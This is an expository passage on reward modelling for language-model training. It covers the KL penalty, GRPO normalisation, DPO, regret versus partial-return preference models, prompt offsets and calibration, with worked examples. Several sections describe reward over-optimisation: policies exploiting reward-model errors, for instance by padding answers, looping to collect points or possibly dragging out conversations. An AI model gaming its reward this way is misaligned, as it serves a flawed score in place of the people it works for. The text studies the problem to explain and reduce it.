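| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Average of seven benchmarks |
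|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 85.8 |

The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8, less than the new model with 1.7 billion. Most of this improvement seems to come from the cleaning. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't improve on the starting model. Human checks raised the average score by 0.4 points when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines for each pair, a search engine and other language models to consult.

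These scores measure how often a reward model picks the right response, which doesn't guarantee that it will train a good policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, came closer to measuring the practical benefit. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger reward model. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt, and the larger model rated that choice.

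The gain in quality grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. On the fitted curve, the increase from 600 to 6,000 comparisons provides about 41% of the gain between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest reward model, plain ln *M* fitted almost equally well, so the data there don't settle the exact formula, but they do rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. The experiment selected among responses that a fixed model had already written, so it doesn't show how much a policy would improve through reinforcement learning.

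### How the score reaches the policy

A robot receives a reward at every step. If it leans too far and starts to fall, low rewards follow almost immediately, which helps the algorithm identify which action caused the problem.

The reward model gives each response a single score, after the last token. If a 300-token answer contains one false sentence, the score may be low, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. In the simplest algorithms, a low score makes all 300 tokens less likely. The policy can learn which sentence was wrong only from other responses that contain similar text without the error.

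Developers also subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The reward for response *y* to prompt *x* is then

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*)],

where π and π<sub>start</sub> are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become more likely to write the response, the logarithm is positive and the reward goes down. If it has become less likely, the reward goes up slightly. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

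Small changes in token probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose training has made each of 200 tokens 5% more likely. The whole response is then about 17,000 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 9.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.98, enough to cancel a sizeable difference in score.

To see what the penalty prevents, it helps to look at the policy that would earn the highest average reward. Aouad and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used here is

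π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β).

The best policy therefore starts from the original probabilities and increases those of high-scoring responses. Suppose the starting model writes response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, and B scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the best policy writes B about 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes B more than 99.9% of the time. Without any penalty, it would always write the highest-scoring response, even if several others were nearly as good.

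The penalty also protects against strange text that the reward model scores highly by mistake. The starting model might give a string of gibberish a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup>. With β at 0.1, the gibberish would need to score about 11.5 points more than a normal response before the best policy became more likely to produce it. The penalty protects much less against errors in ordinary text. If the reward model scores padded answers too highly, and the starting model often writes them, the policy can become wordier with only a small penalty.

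A weaker penalty lets the policy move further, but how far it can usefully move depends on the data. Aouad and colleagues study a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. If the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most *K*, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between responses and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.001, the second term in the braces is about 3. Once the divergence passes 3, further movement can't raise this limit, but it still increases the risk of over-optimisation. A real reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones, which the theory captures only roughly through *p*, so the formula is better as a guide to the trend than as a way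 to set *K*.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A reward model's raw scores have an arbitrary zero point, and their scale rarely suits reinforcement learning. Multiplying every reward by 20 wouldn't change which behaviour earns the most, but it would make the algorithm's updates much larger. It would also make the KL penalty 20 times weaker relative to the reward.

Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation (a measure of spread), which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Rescaling let them keep the other settings that already worked with the games' real rewards, instead of changing those settings to suit the raw scores.

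Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method for text. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.79.

| Score | Score minus average | Normalised score |
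|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.39 |
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.89 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.01 |

Training makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. Adding 10 to all four scores would also add 10 to the average, so the normalised scores wouldn't change. Subtracting the average therefore cancels any arbitrary offset between one prompt's scores and another's.

Normalising also removes the size of the gaps between scores and their overall level, both of which might matter. If the scores were 1.11, 1.04, 0.93 and 0.92, the gaps would be ten times smaller, but the normalised scores would be the same. Four responses with almost identical scores can therefore change the policy as much as four with very different scores, even if the small gaps are only noise. And if all four responses are bad, training still makes the least bad ones more likely.

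Wang, Lin and colleagues describe a version that subtracts the KL penalty after this step, so a given penalty coefficient β has a similar effect whatever the reward model's original scale.

### Combining several scores

Developers sometimes train several reward models on the same task and average their scores, so that one model's mistakes have less influence. Christiano and colleagues did this with the three reward models they also used to choose pairs for labelling. They normalised each model's scores before averaging, because otherwise the model with the widest spread of scores would have dominated. Suppose one model scores two clips 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 10. The plain averages are 0.5 and 5, so the second clip scores far higher, even though each model ranks a different clip higher.

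An average can also hide disagreement. If three models give a response scores of 1.5, 1.4 and −0.5, the average is 0.8. Another response that gets 0.7 from all three has a slightly lower average but is probably a safer choice. A cautious rule would use the lowest score, which is −0.5 for the first response and 0.7 for the second. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which combining models or scoring cautiously reduced over-optimisation. In the title of one of these studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. This makes sense, because models trained on the same comparisons tend to share some mistakes, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them make.

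Combining scores for different goals is harder, because the developer has to decide how much each goal matters. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. A full answer scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety, while a refusal scores −1.0 and 1.0. If the developer adds the two scores, the full answer wins 0.5 to 0. If safety counts double, the refusal wins 1.0 to −1.0. With any weighted sum, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score.

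For Llama 2, Meta used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The training reward used only the safety score if the prompt might lead to an unsafe response or if the safety score fell below a threshold. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score. This prevents an unsafe answer from getting credit for being helpful, although the result depends heavily on the threshold and on the safety model's accuracy near it.

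### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model because it relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. That formula gives the policy for any set of scores, but one can also rearrange it to find the scores for which a given policy would be best:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*)] + *c*(*x*).

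The last term, *c*(*x*), depends only on the prompt. It is therefore the same for both responses in a comparison and disappears from the score gap. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(preferred) / π<sub>start</sub>(preferred)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π<sub>start</sub>(rejected)]),

where σ is again the logistic function. Everything in this loss comes from the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. The developer can train the policy on a dataset of comparisons in the same way as a reward model, with no scores to normalise and no reinforcement learning.

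Suppose training has made the preferred response three times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected response half as likely. The ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of 6, and ln 6 is 1.79. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives a score gap of 0.18, so the policy implies a probability of only 0.54 that a rater would choose the preferred response. To reach 0.8, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about a million, which would only require making each token of a 200-token response 7% more likely.

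The loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the ratio grows by a factor of 5. The lost probability must go to other text, which may be better or worse than either response.

DPO in its basic form learns only from responses already in the dataset. A reward model can score new responses as the policy changes, so reinforcement learning continues to get feedback on the policy's current outputs. A simple comparison of the two methods therefore can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using newer responses.

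Online DPO removes the second difference. In the version that Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used for creative writing, training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two stories for each prompt.
2. A judge model compares them in both orders and outputs a verdict each time.
3. The system drops the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.
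4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss.

This approach still needs a model that can judge new text, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity. The judge's quality also matters. Training the judge on story comparisons beforehand roughly doubled the policy's peak rating, from 476 to 961, when the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger models produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. A separate model with 32 billion parameters supplied both the labels for training the judges and the final ratings. The ratings therefore reflect that model's judgments, and human readers might have ranked the policies differently.

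The DeepMind result favours a separate reward model, since training the policy directly was not competitive, but the winning method included several other changes. The choice of dataset can also affect the comparison. Melikidze and colleagues got their best DPO policy and their worst reward model from the same dataset, so a comparison on that dataset alone would have favoured DPO.

Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues in which quality rose and then fell as training continued, a pattern also seen with reward models. A policy trained with DPO has no separate score to exploit, but it can still generalise wrongly from a limited set of comparisons.

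## What a score learned from clips represents

If raters compare clips by adding up the rewards they see in each, the reward model learns step scores that estimate those rewards. If raters choose in some other way, the same training produces scores that mean something else and may not be safe to use as rewards for a policy.

### Partial return and regret

The standard assumption is that people compare clips by their partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within each clip:

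*P*(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ*r*<sub>1</sub> − Σ*r*<sub>2</sub>),

where *r* is the reward the rater has in mind for each step and σ is the logistic function. Under this assumption, nothing outside the clip matters, including how good the situation was at the start and how good it is at the end.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions gave up less expected future reward. The definition needs two quantities. *V*(*s*) is the expected total reward from situation *s* onwards if every action from then on is the best available. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total if the next action is *a* and all later actions are the best available. The regret of one action is the difference between them, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps:

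regret = Σ [*V*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − *Q*(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*)].

It is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. The probability of a preference is then

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret<sub>2</sub> − regret<sub>1</sub>).

When actions have no chance effects, the intermediate terms cancel and the regret of a clip becomes

regret = *V*(start) − [Σ*r* + *V*(end)].

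Partial return is therefore one of three parts of regret. The other two measure how promising the situation was before and after the clip.

In one of the researchers' examples, a vehicle crosses a grid and loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips each show two steps, one towards the goal and one away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will be indifferent. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, where the best possible total is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, which covers the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. The regret model predicts that raters will prefer the first clip with probability σ(4), or 0.98.

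In another example, the two models rank a pair of clips differently. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to hit the wall but ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 50. The first clip has the higher partial return, 0 against −1, because the crash comes after it ends. But its regret is 50, because the driver started in a safe position and ended up about to crash. The second clip has no regret if a scrape was the best outcome still available. Knox and colleagues expect most readers to prefer the second clip.

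The two models agree when both clips begin in the same situation, run until the task ends and involve no chance. They differ most for short clips cut from the middle of a run, like those Christiano and colleagues used. The raters in the Enduro experiment, who favoured any progress towards passing a car, probably considered more than the rewards within the clip.

### What unlimited comparisons would settle

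Even perfect raters with unlimited time might not supply enough information to recover what they want. Knox and colleagues examine this by imagining that one preference model labels every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. The model is *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits those labels makes the same policies optimal as the reward function that generated them. The two functions can still assign different rewards.

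The regret model passes this test. A clip's regret is never below zero, and it is zero only when every action in the clip is a best action. If every pair is labelled, the zero-regret clips rank highest, and together they show which actions are best in every situation. The proof requires only that the clip with less regret wins more than half the time, so it holds for both noisy and perfectly consistent labels.

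Partial return can fail the test in three cases.

Suppose a player can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the win were worth 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 on average and the safe option would be better. But a rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last in both versions, so no number of these consistent labels can show whether to gamble.

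The same thing can happen when nothing is random. Suppose a vehicle can either drive into a ditch, which loses 10 points and ends the run, or reach its destination in two steps. If each step loses 4 points, continuing is better because it loses only 8 in total. If each step loses 6, the ditch is better because continuing loses 12. In both cases, though, an ordinary step beats the ditch when one-step clips are compared. Longer clips would solve this particular problem, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar one for any fixed clip length.

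Noisy labels contain the missing information, because the share of "wrong" answers depends on the size of the gap. If raters follow the logistic curve, they choose the safe option over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Detecting that difference would take a huge number of labels, and inferring the size of the gap from it would work only if people's mistakes followed the curve exactly. Knox and colleagues think an algorithm shouldn't have to rely on errors being so precisely distributed.

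**Runs of different lengths.** When clips are equally long, the labels can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, even if the labels are noisy. In the grid example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 leaves every predicted preference the same, but the best policy then avoids the goal to keep collecting points. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best if every run has the same length. This may be partly why researchers often fix the length of runs, as Christiano and colleagues did when they let robots continue after a fall. The regret model is sensitive to the constant, because changing which actions are best also changes which clips have the least regret.

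**One-step clips.** Suppose one action earns 1 point now, and another earns nothing now but leads to 2 points on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.8 and the second action is better. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 0.8 and the first is better. The partial return of a one-step clip contains only the immediate reward, so labels based on it favor the first action in both cases, and the developer has to choose the discount factor on other grounds. Regret includes the discounted future even for a single step, so labels based on regret depend on the discount factor.

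These results show how informative labels would be if raters followed each model, but they provide no evidence that people do. The regret model makes a demanding prediction in the gambling example. When the win is worth 11, it predicts that a rater will prefer a clip of someone gambling and losing 10 points to a clip of someone playing safe, because gambling was the better decision.

### What people preferred in a delivery game

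Knox and colleagues tested both models on people, using a simple game in which a van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the run. Each move subtracts 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. Coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the points as amounts of money and had them play practice rounds. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long.

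Since everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They tested 143 people but excluded 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. The table shows how well different assumptions predicted labels held back during fitting.

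| Assumption about what people compare | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every pair is a coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start, partial return and end, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them very well. A model would get a loss of 0.620 by giving every label a probability of 0.54, and a loss of 0.573 by giving every label 0.56. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the difference might be smaller for clips drawn at random from ordinary play.

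The last row shows how people's preferences differed from regret. Partial return gives the three parts weights of 0, 1 and 0, while regret gives them −1, 1 and 1. The weights that fitted best were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half to how good its starting position was, so they gave a van some credit for starting next to its destination.

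Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. It didn't improve any of the predictions, possibly because the screening had already removed the most careless participants.

The researchers then hid the true rewards, learned a reward function from the labels under each model, and calculated the best policy for each reward function. On their scale, a policy that acts at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With the first 1,437 preferences, the policy from the regret model scored 0.999 and the one from the partial return model scored −12.7.

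Almost all of this difference came from the undetermined constant. In the first batch, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the run ended, so the labels couldn't show whether an extra move was good or bad. The researchers collected a second batch that included clips where the run ended early, and set the reward after the end to zero. With these clips added, both models led to nearly perfect policies with about 180 labels or more. When they removed the early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7.

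The regret model kept a smaller advantage, producing nearly perfect policies more often when there were only about 18 to 90 labels. In 100 randomly generated versions of the game, each model learned from simulated labels that followed its own rule. With 30 labels, the regret model led to a nearly perfect policy in 83 versions and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.

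Learning from regret takes more computation. Regret depends on the best behaviour under the reward function being fitted, which can change with every update to that function. To avoid solving the game again each time, Knox and colleagues prepared policies for 70 reward functions in advance and used whichever did best under the current function as an estimate. This worked for a reward function with six adjustable weights, but fitting was still slower and less stable than with partial return, and a large neural network would make both problems harder.

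### Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward

Most reward models for clips use the standard loss, which assumes that labels follow partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied what a network learns from this loss when the labels follow regret instead, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023).

Both preference models have the form

*P*(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ*g*<sub>1</sub> − Σ*g*<sub>2</sub>),

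where *g* is a number for each step. If the labels follow partial return, the *g* that fits them is the reward. If they follow regret, it is the optimal advantage, the negative of an action's regret:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

The loss and the network are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the training procedure which quantity the network has learned. The table shows how different the two quantities are in the grid example.

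| Step | Reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Into the edge of the grid, without moving | −1 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

Using the advantages in the second column as a reward is a mistake, but it is harmless when the values are exact, because the best policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. A policy that always takes the best action therefore collects a total of 0, and any other policy collects less.

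Optimal advantages can be easier to learn from than the true reward. The true reward gives a vehicle the same −1 for a good step and a bad one, so the policy can learn the difference only by eventually reaching the goal. Advantages score the two steps differently right away. In simulations on 100 tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. This extra learning was also unnecessary, since choosing the highest-scoring action in each situation is already the best policy. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler approach when the labels follow regret.

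Problems arise when the network's estimates contain errors. The labels still don't determine the constant, so the best action in a situation might score well above or below 0. Suppose every score in the grid example is 1.2 too high. A step towards the goal then scores 1.2 and a step away scores −0.8. The vehicle gains 0.4 points each time it drives back and forth, so it can score more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If every such loop loses points, the policy is instead biased towards ending the run, even when the task is to keep going.

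To see how often this matters, the researchers ran 1,080 simulations on small grids and compared using the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning with using the same scores directly to pick the best action. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which use did better depended, as the researchers had predicted, on whether the highest-scoring loop gained or lost points. The mistake therefore usually did no harm. If people don't judge by partial return, this may help explain why the standard method has still worked so well. However, all the labels came from a program that followed regret, so the tests show what happens if raters choose this way, not whether they do.

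Adding clips that continue past the end of a run, with zero reward for the extra steps, moved the best score in each situation closer to 0 but didn't fully remove the bias. The researchers could remove it by shifting the scores in each situation until the best one was exactly 0. They advise against this in practice, because if the labels actually followed partial return, the shift could change which policy is best.

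Rewards and advantages also differ in how well they transfer to a changed environment. If someone closes a road, a reward such as "each step subtracts 1 point" still holds, but an advantage such as "driving north is the best action here" may not. Which of the two the network has learned therefore matters more to a developer who wants to reuse its scores after such a change.

Knox and colleagues reinterpret how language models are trained, without running a new experiment on them. Comparing two responses means comparing two one-step clips, and developers usually train the policy as though the conversation ended after the response. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is hard to justify for a chatbot because one response affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user asks how much tax they owe, and one response guesses while the other asks which country they live in. The guess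 might win if a rater judged only the help given so far, so a rater who prefers the question is probably thinking about the next answer.

If so, the score is better understood as an optimal advantage. It already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is correct, and the developer doesn't need to assume anything about the discount factor. The training code stays the same. The distinction would matter if developers added up scores over a whole conversation. Conversations vary in length, so scores that were slightly too high could reward a chatbot for dragging them out, much as the vehicle gained by driving back and forth.

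### The case for partial return

Raters can judge clips by regret only if they can recognise good play. A chess beginner who watches a player give up a queen to force a win six moves later will probably see a terrible mistake, although the move has zero regret. The beginner's label reflects what they believe about the game as well as what they want. Partial return doesn't require this knowledge, because raters need only judge what happens in the clip. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was often hard to find, and regret still fitted the labels better than partial return did. But the game takes only minutes to learn, so that result is weak evidence about tasks that require real expertise.

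Chance creates another difficulty because a poor decision can have an excellent outcome, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Regret predicts that raters will disapprove of the decision, while partial return predicts that they will approve. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which way they judge.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat a third possibility as a separate model, the change in expected return:

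Σ*r* + *V*(end) − *V*(start).

This measure accounts for the situation before and after the clip, as regret does, but it also gives credit for luck. The lottery winner scores well because the prize counts and nothing is subtracted for the bad odds. When chance plays no part, the measure is exactly the negative of regret. The original delivery game had no chance events, so its data support both models equally and can't show whether people were judging decisions or prospects.

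A developer who doesn't know how raters choose also has practical reasons to use partial return. In the 2022 simulations, assuming partial return when the labels followed regret worked better than assuming regret when the labels followed partial return. When clips were 20 steps long and the labels contained no noise, the two models performed about equally well, presumably because a long clip shows more of the consequences of each action. Partial return is much simpler to compute, and far more research has used it.

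Later researchers have tried to keep the advantages of regret while relaxing its requirements, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe two such methods. Contrastive preference learning (Hejna and colleagues, 2023) assumes regret but trains a policy directly from the comparisons, so it never has to recalculate the best behaviour for each candidate reward function. Bootstrapped return (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) resembles the change in expected return but doesn't assume that the rater knows how the environment works or measures prospects by the best possible play, so it describes the chess beginner more naturally.

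### Steering raters towards one model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose as the model assumes, rather than looking for a model that fits people better. They wanted to influence how participants turned their goals into choices without changing the goals themselves. Most of the experiments used the delivery game with no chance events, where regret and the change in expected return are equivalent.

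In the first experiment, participants saw either the partial return or the regret of each clip while they chose. This requires knowing the true rewards, which a real project would be trying to learn, so the experiment mainly tested whether people could be influenced. The next experiments used methods that would work in practice. The researchers taught participants to calculate one of the quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and asked them to use it when choosing. Some participants then labelled clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards.

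The simplest method changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. The table compares each method with its control group. The last column shows whether a reward function learned from the labels, assuming the intended preference model, led to good policies more often than one learned from the control group's labels.

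| Method | Target | People in the steered group | Labels moved towards the target? | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Better |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Teaching, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Better |
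| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 | No clear change | Better |

The third row shows that labels can follow the assumed model more closely and still produce a worse reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to the identifiability problems of partial return.

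Teaching regret didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants taught regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at an average of 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 for those taught partial return. They also felt less able to judge the quantity they had learned, though they agreed with it more (6.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8). There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's labels already matched regret better than the partial return group's labels matched partial return after training. People may find it easier to judge by regret intuitively than to calculate it.

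A last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random location. Asking about better decision-making didn't clearly move labels towards regret. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move labels towards the change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret. Even people who study these models evidently find it hard to predict a question's effect from its wording.

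The evidence for steering is fairly weak apart from the first experiment. With nine or ten people in a group, one unusual participant can change the result a lot, and the statistical tests treated each label as a separate observation even though each person supplied about 50. The screening may also have made the groups less comparable. In the first teaching experiment, the researchers replaced 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the group taught partial return for failing comprehension or attention checks, but only 1 of 11 in the group taught regret. The researchers judged the policies by comparing curves, without a statistical test.

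The experiments suggest that labelling instructions help determine what a score represents. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to count only events they could see, which pushes raters towards judging clips by partial return, as the loss assumes. A developer who asks which clip shows better play may get something closer to an optimal advantage from the same network. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that deliberately collecting both kinds of label could be useful. For example, partial-return labels would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while advantage labels would show that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

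## What a score for a text response represents

For text, training determines only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The more consistently raters prefer one response to the other, the larger the difference. Neither a score nor the size of a difference has to match how good the responses are.

### Each prompt has its own zero

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between them. This constant is the prompt's *offset*. Suppose responses to a request for a poem score between 3 and 6, while answers to a tax question score between −1 and 2. A poem that scores 3 is then the worst of its group, even though it scores higher than the best tax answer.

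Offsets make no difference when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, and group-relative normalisation cancels them during reinforcement learning. They matter when a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps those above a threshold, for example to build a training set. A threshold of 2.5 would keep every poem, including the bad ones, and discard every tax answer.

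*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much offsets between prompts matter in practice. It used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with four responses per prompt, each rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored all 1,512 responses, and the study kept the 30% that each model scored highest. The kept responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Raw scores were therefore quite useful across prompts, even though offsets could in principle have made them worthless.

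The researchers then removed the offsets by subtracting from each score the average that the same reward model gave to 12 other responses to that prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better responses than others. If all four answers to an easy question are good, subtracting the prompt's average makes them look mediocre.

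Three of the models had learned from comparisons alone, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. The other three had learned from ratings, which constrain the offsets, and they lost 0.07 to 0.15 points. So the offsets contained information even when the loss did not constrain them. A likely reason is that the same network scores responses to every prompt, so a feature that raises scores for one prompt, such as accuracy, tends to raise them for all prompts.

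The offsets between prompts vary far more than quality does. On the newer HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could reflect better responses, because different models wrote the ones in HelpSteer2. But a developer who reuses a threshold on new data can't tell from the scores alone whether the responses have improved or the offsets have changed.

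Training can constrain the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the term selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by the model trained without it. The model without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing between the models by the usual accuracy test would have meant picking the worse filter. It isn't clear how much the improved filtering helps fine-tuning. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the offsets and found no difference between the resulting models.

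Raters can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. If each prompt's scores follow a bell curve, the scores in these pairs are also further apart on average than in same-prompt pairs, which makes the labels less noisy. But the raters' task becomes stranger, since they have to decide whether a decent poem is better than a good answer to a tax question, and a response might win only because its prompt was easy.

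### When a gap can be read as a probability

For two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model converts a score gap of 0.8 into a predicted 69% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. This prediction is reliable only if the reward model is *calibrated*, which means that raters choose the higher-scoring response in about 69% of the pairs that get a prediction of 69%.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual measure, the expected calibration error. The tester sorts pairs into groups by predicted probability, finds the difference in each group between the average prediction and the share of pairs on which raters agree with the model, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 600 pairs an average probability of 0.9, but raters agree with it on 80% of them. It gives another 400 pairs an average of 0.6, and raters agree on 60%. The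 differences are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.06.

Multiplying score gaps by a constant can correct a model that is consistently overconfident. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does this for a judge model, using a constant fitted to human choices. For a gap of 2, the plain formula predicts that people will agree with the judge 88% of the time. If they agree only 73% of the time, a multiplier of 0.5 corrects the prediction, because it reduces the gap to 1 and σ(1) is 0.73. The order of the responses doesn't change. The fit uses only pairs where the person picked a winner, so the corrected probability is the chance that a person agrees with the judge, given that they have a preference.

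*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, and found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper suggests that a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. Because the benchmark designates a best answer, this experiment measures the chance of being right rather than the share of people who would agree.

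A reward model can also have a low calibration error because large errors cancel. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of coding pairs, where raters agree with the model 90% of the time, and poetry pairs, where they agree 50% of the time. If the model gives its preferred response a probability of 0.7 in every pair, its overall calibration error is zero, but that probability is 20 points too low for coding and 20 points too high for poetry. A model calibrated on one mix of prompts and raters may therefore be miscalibrated on another.

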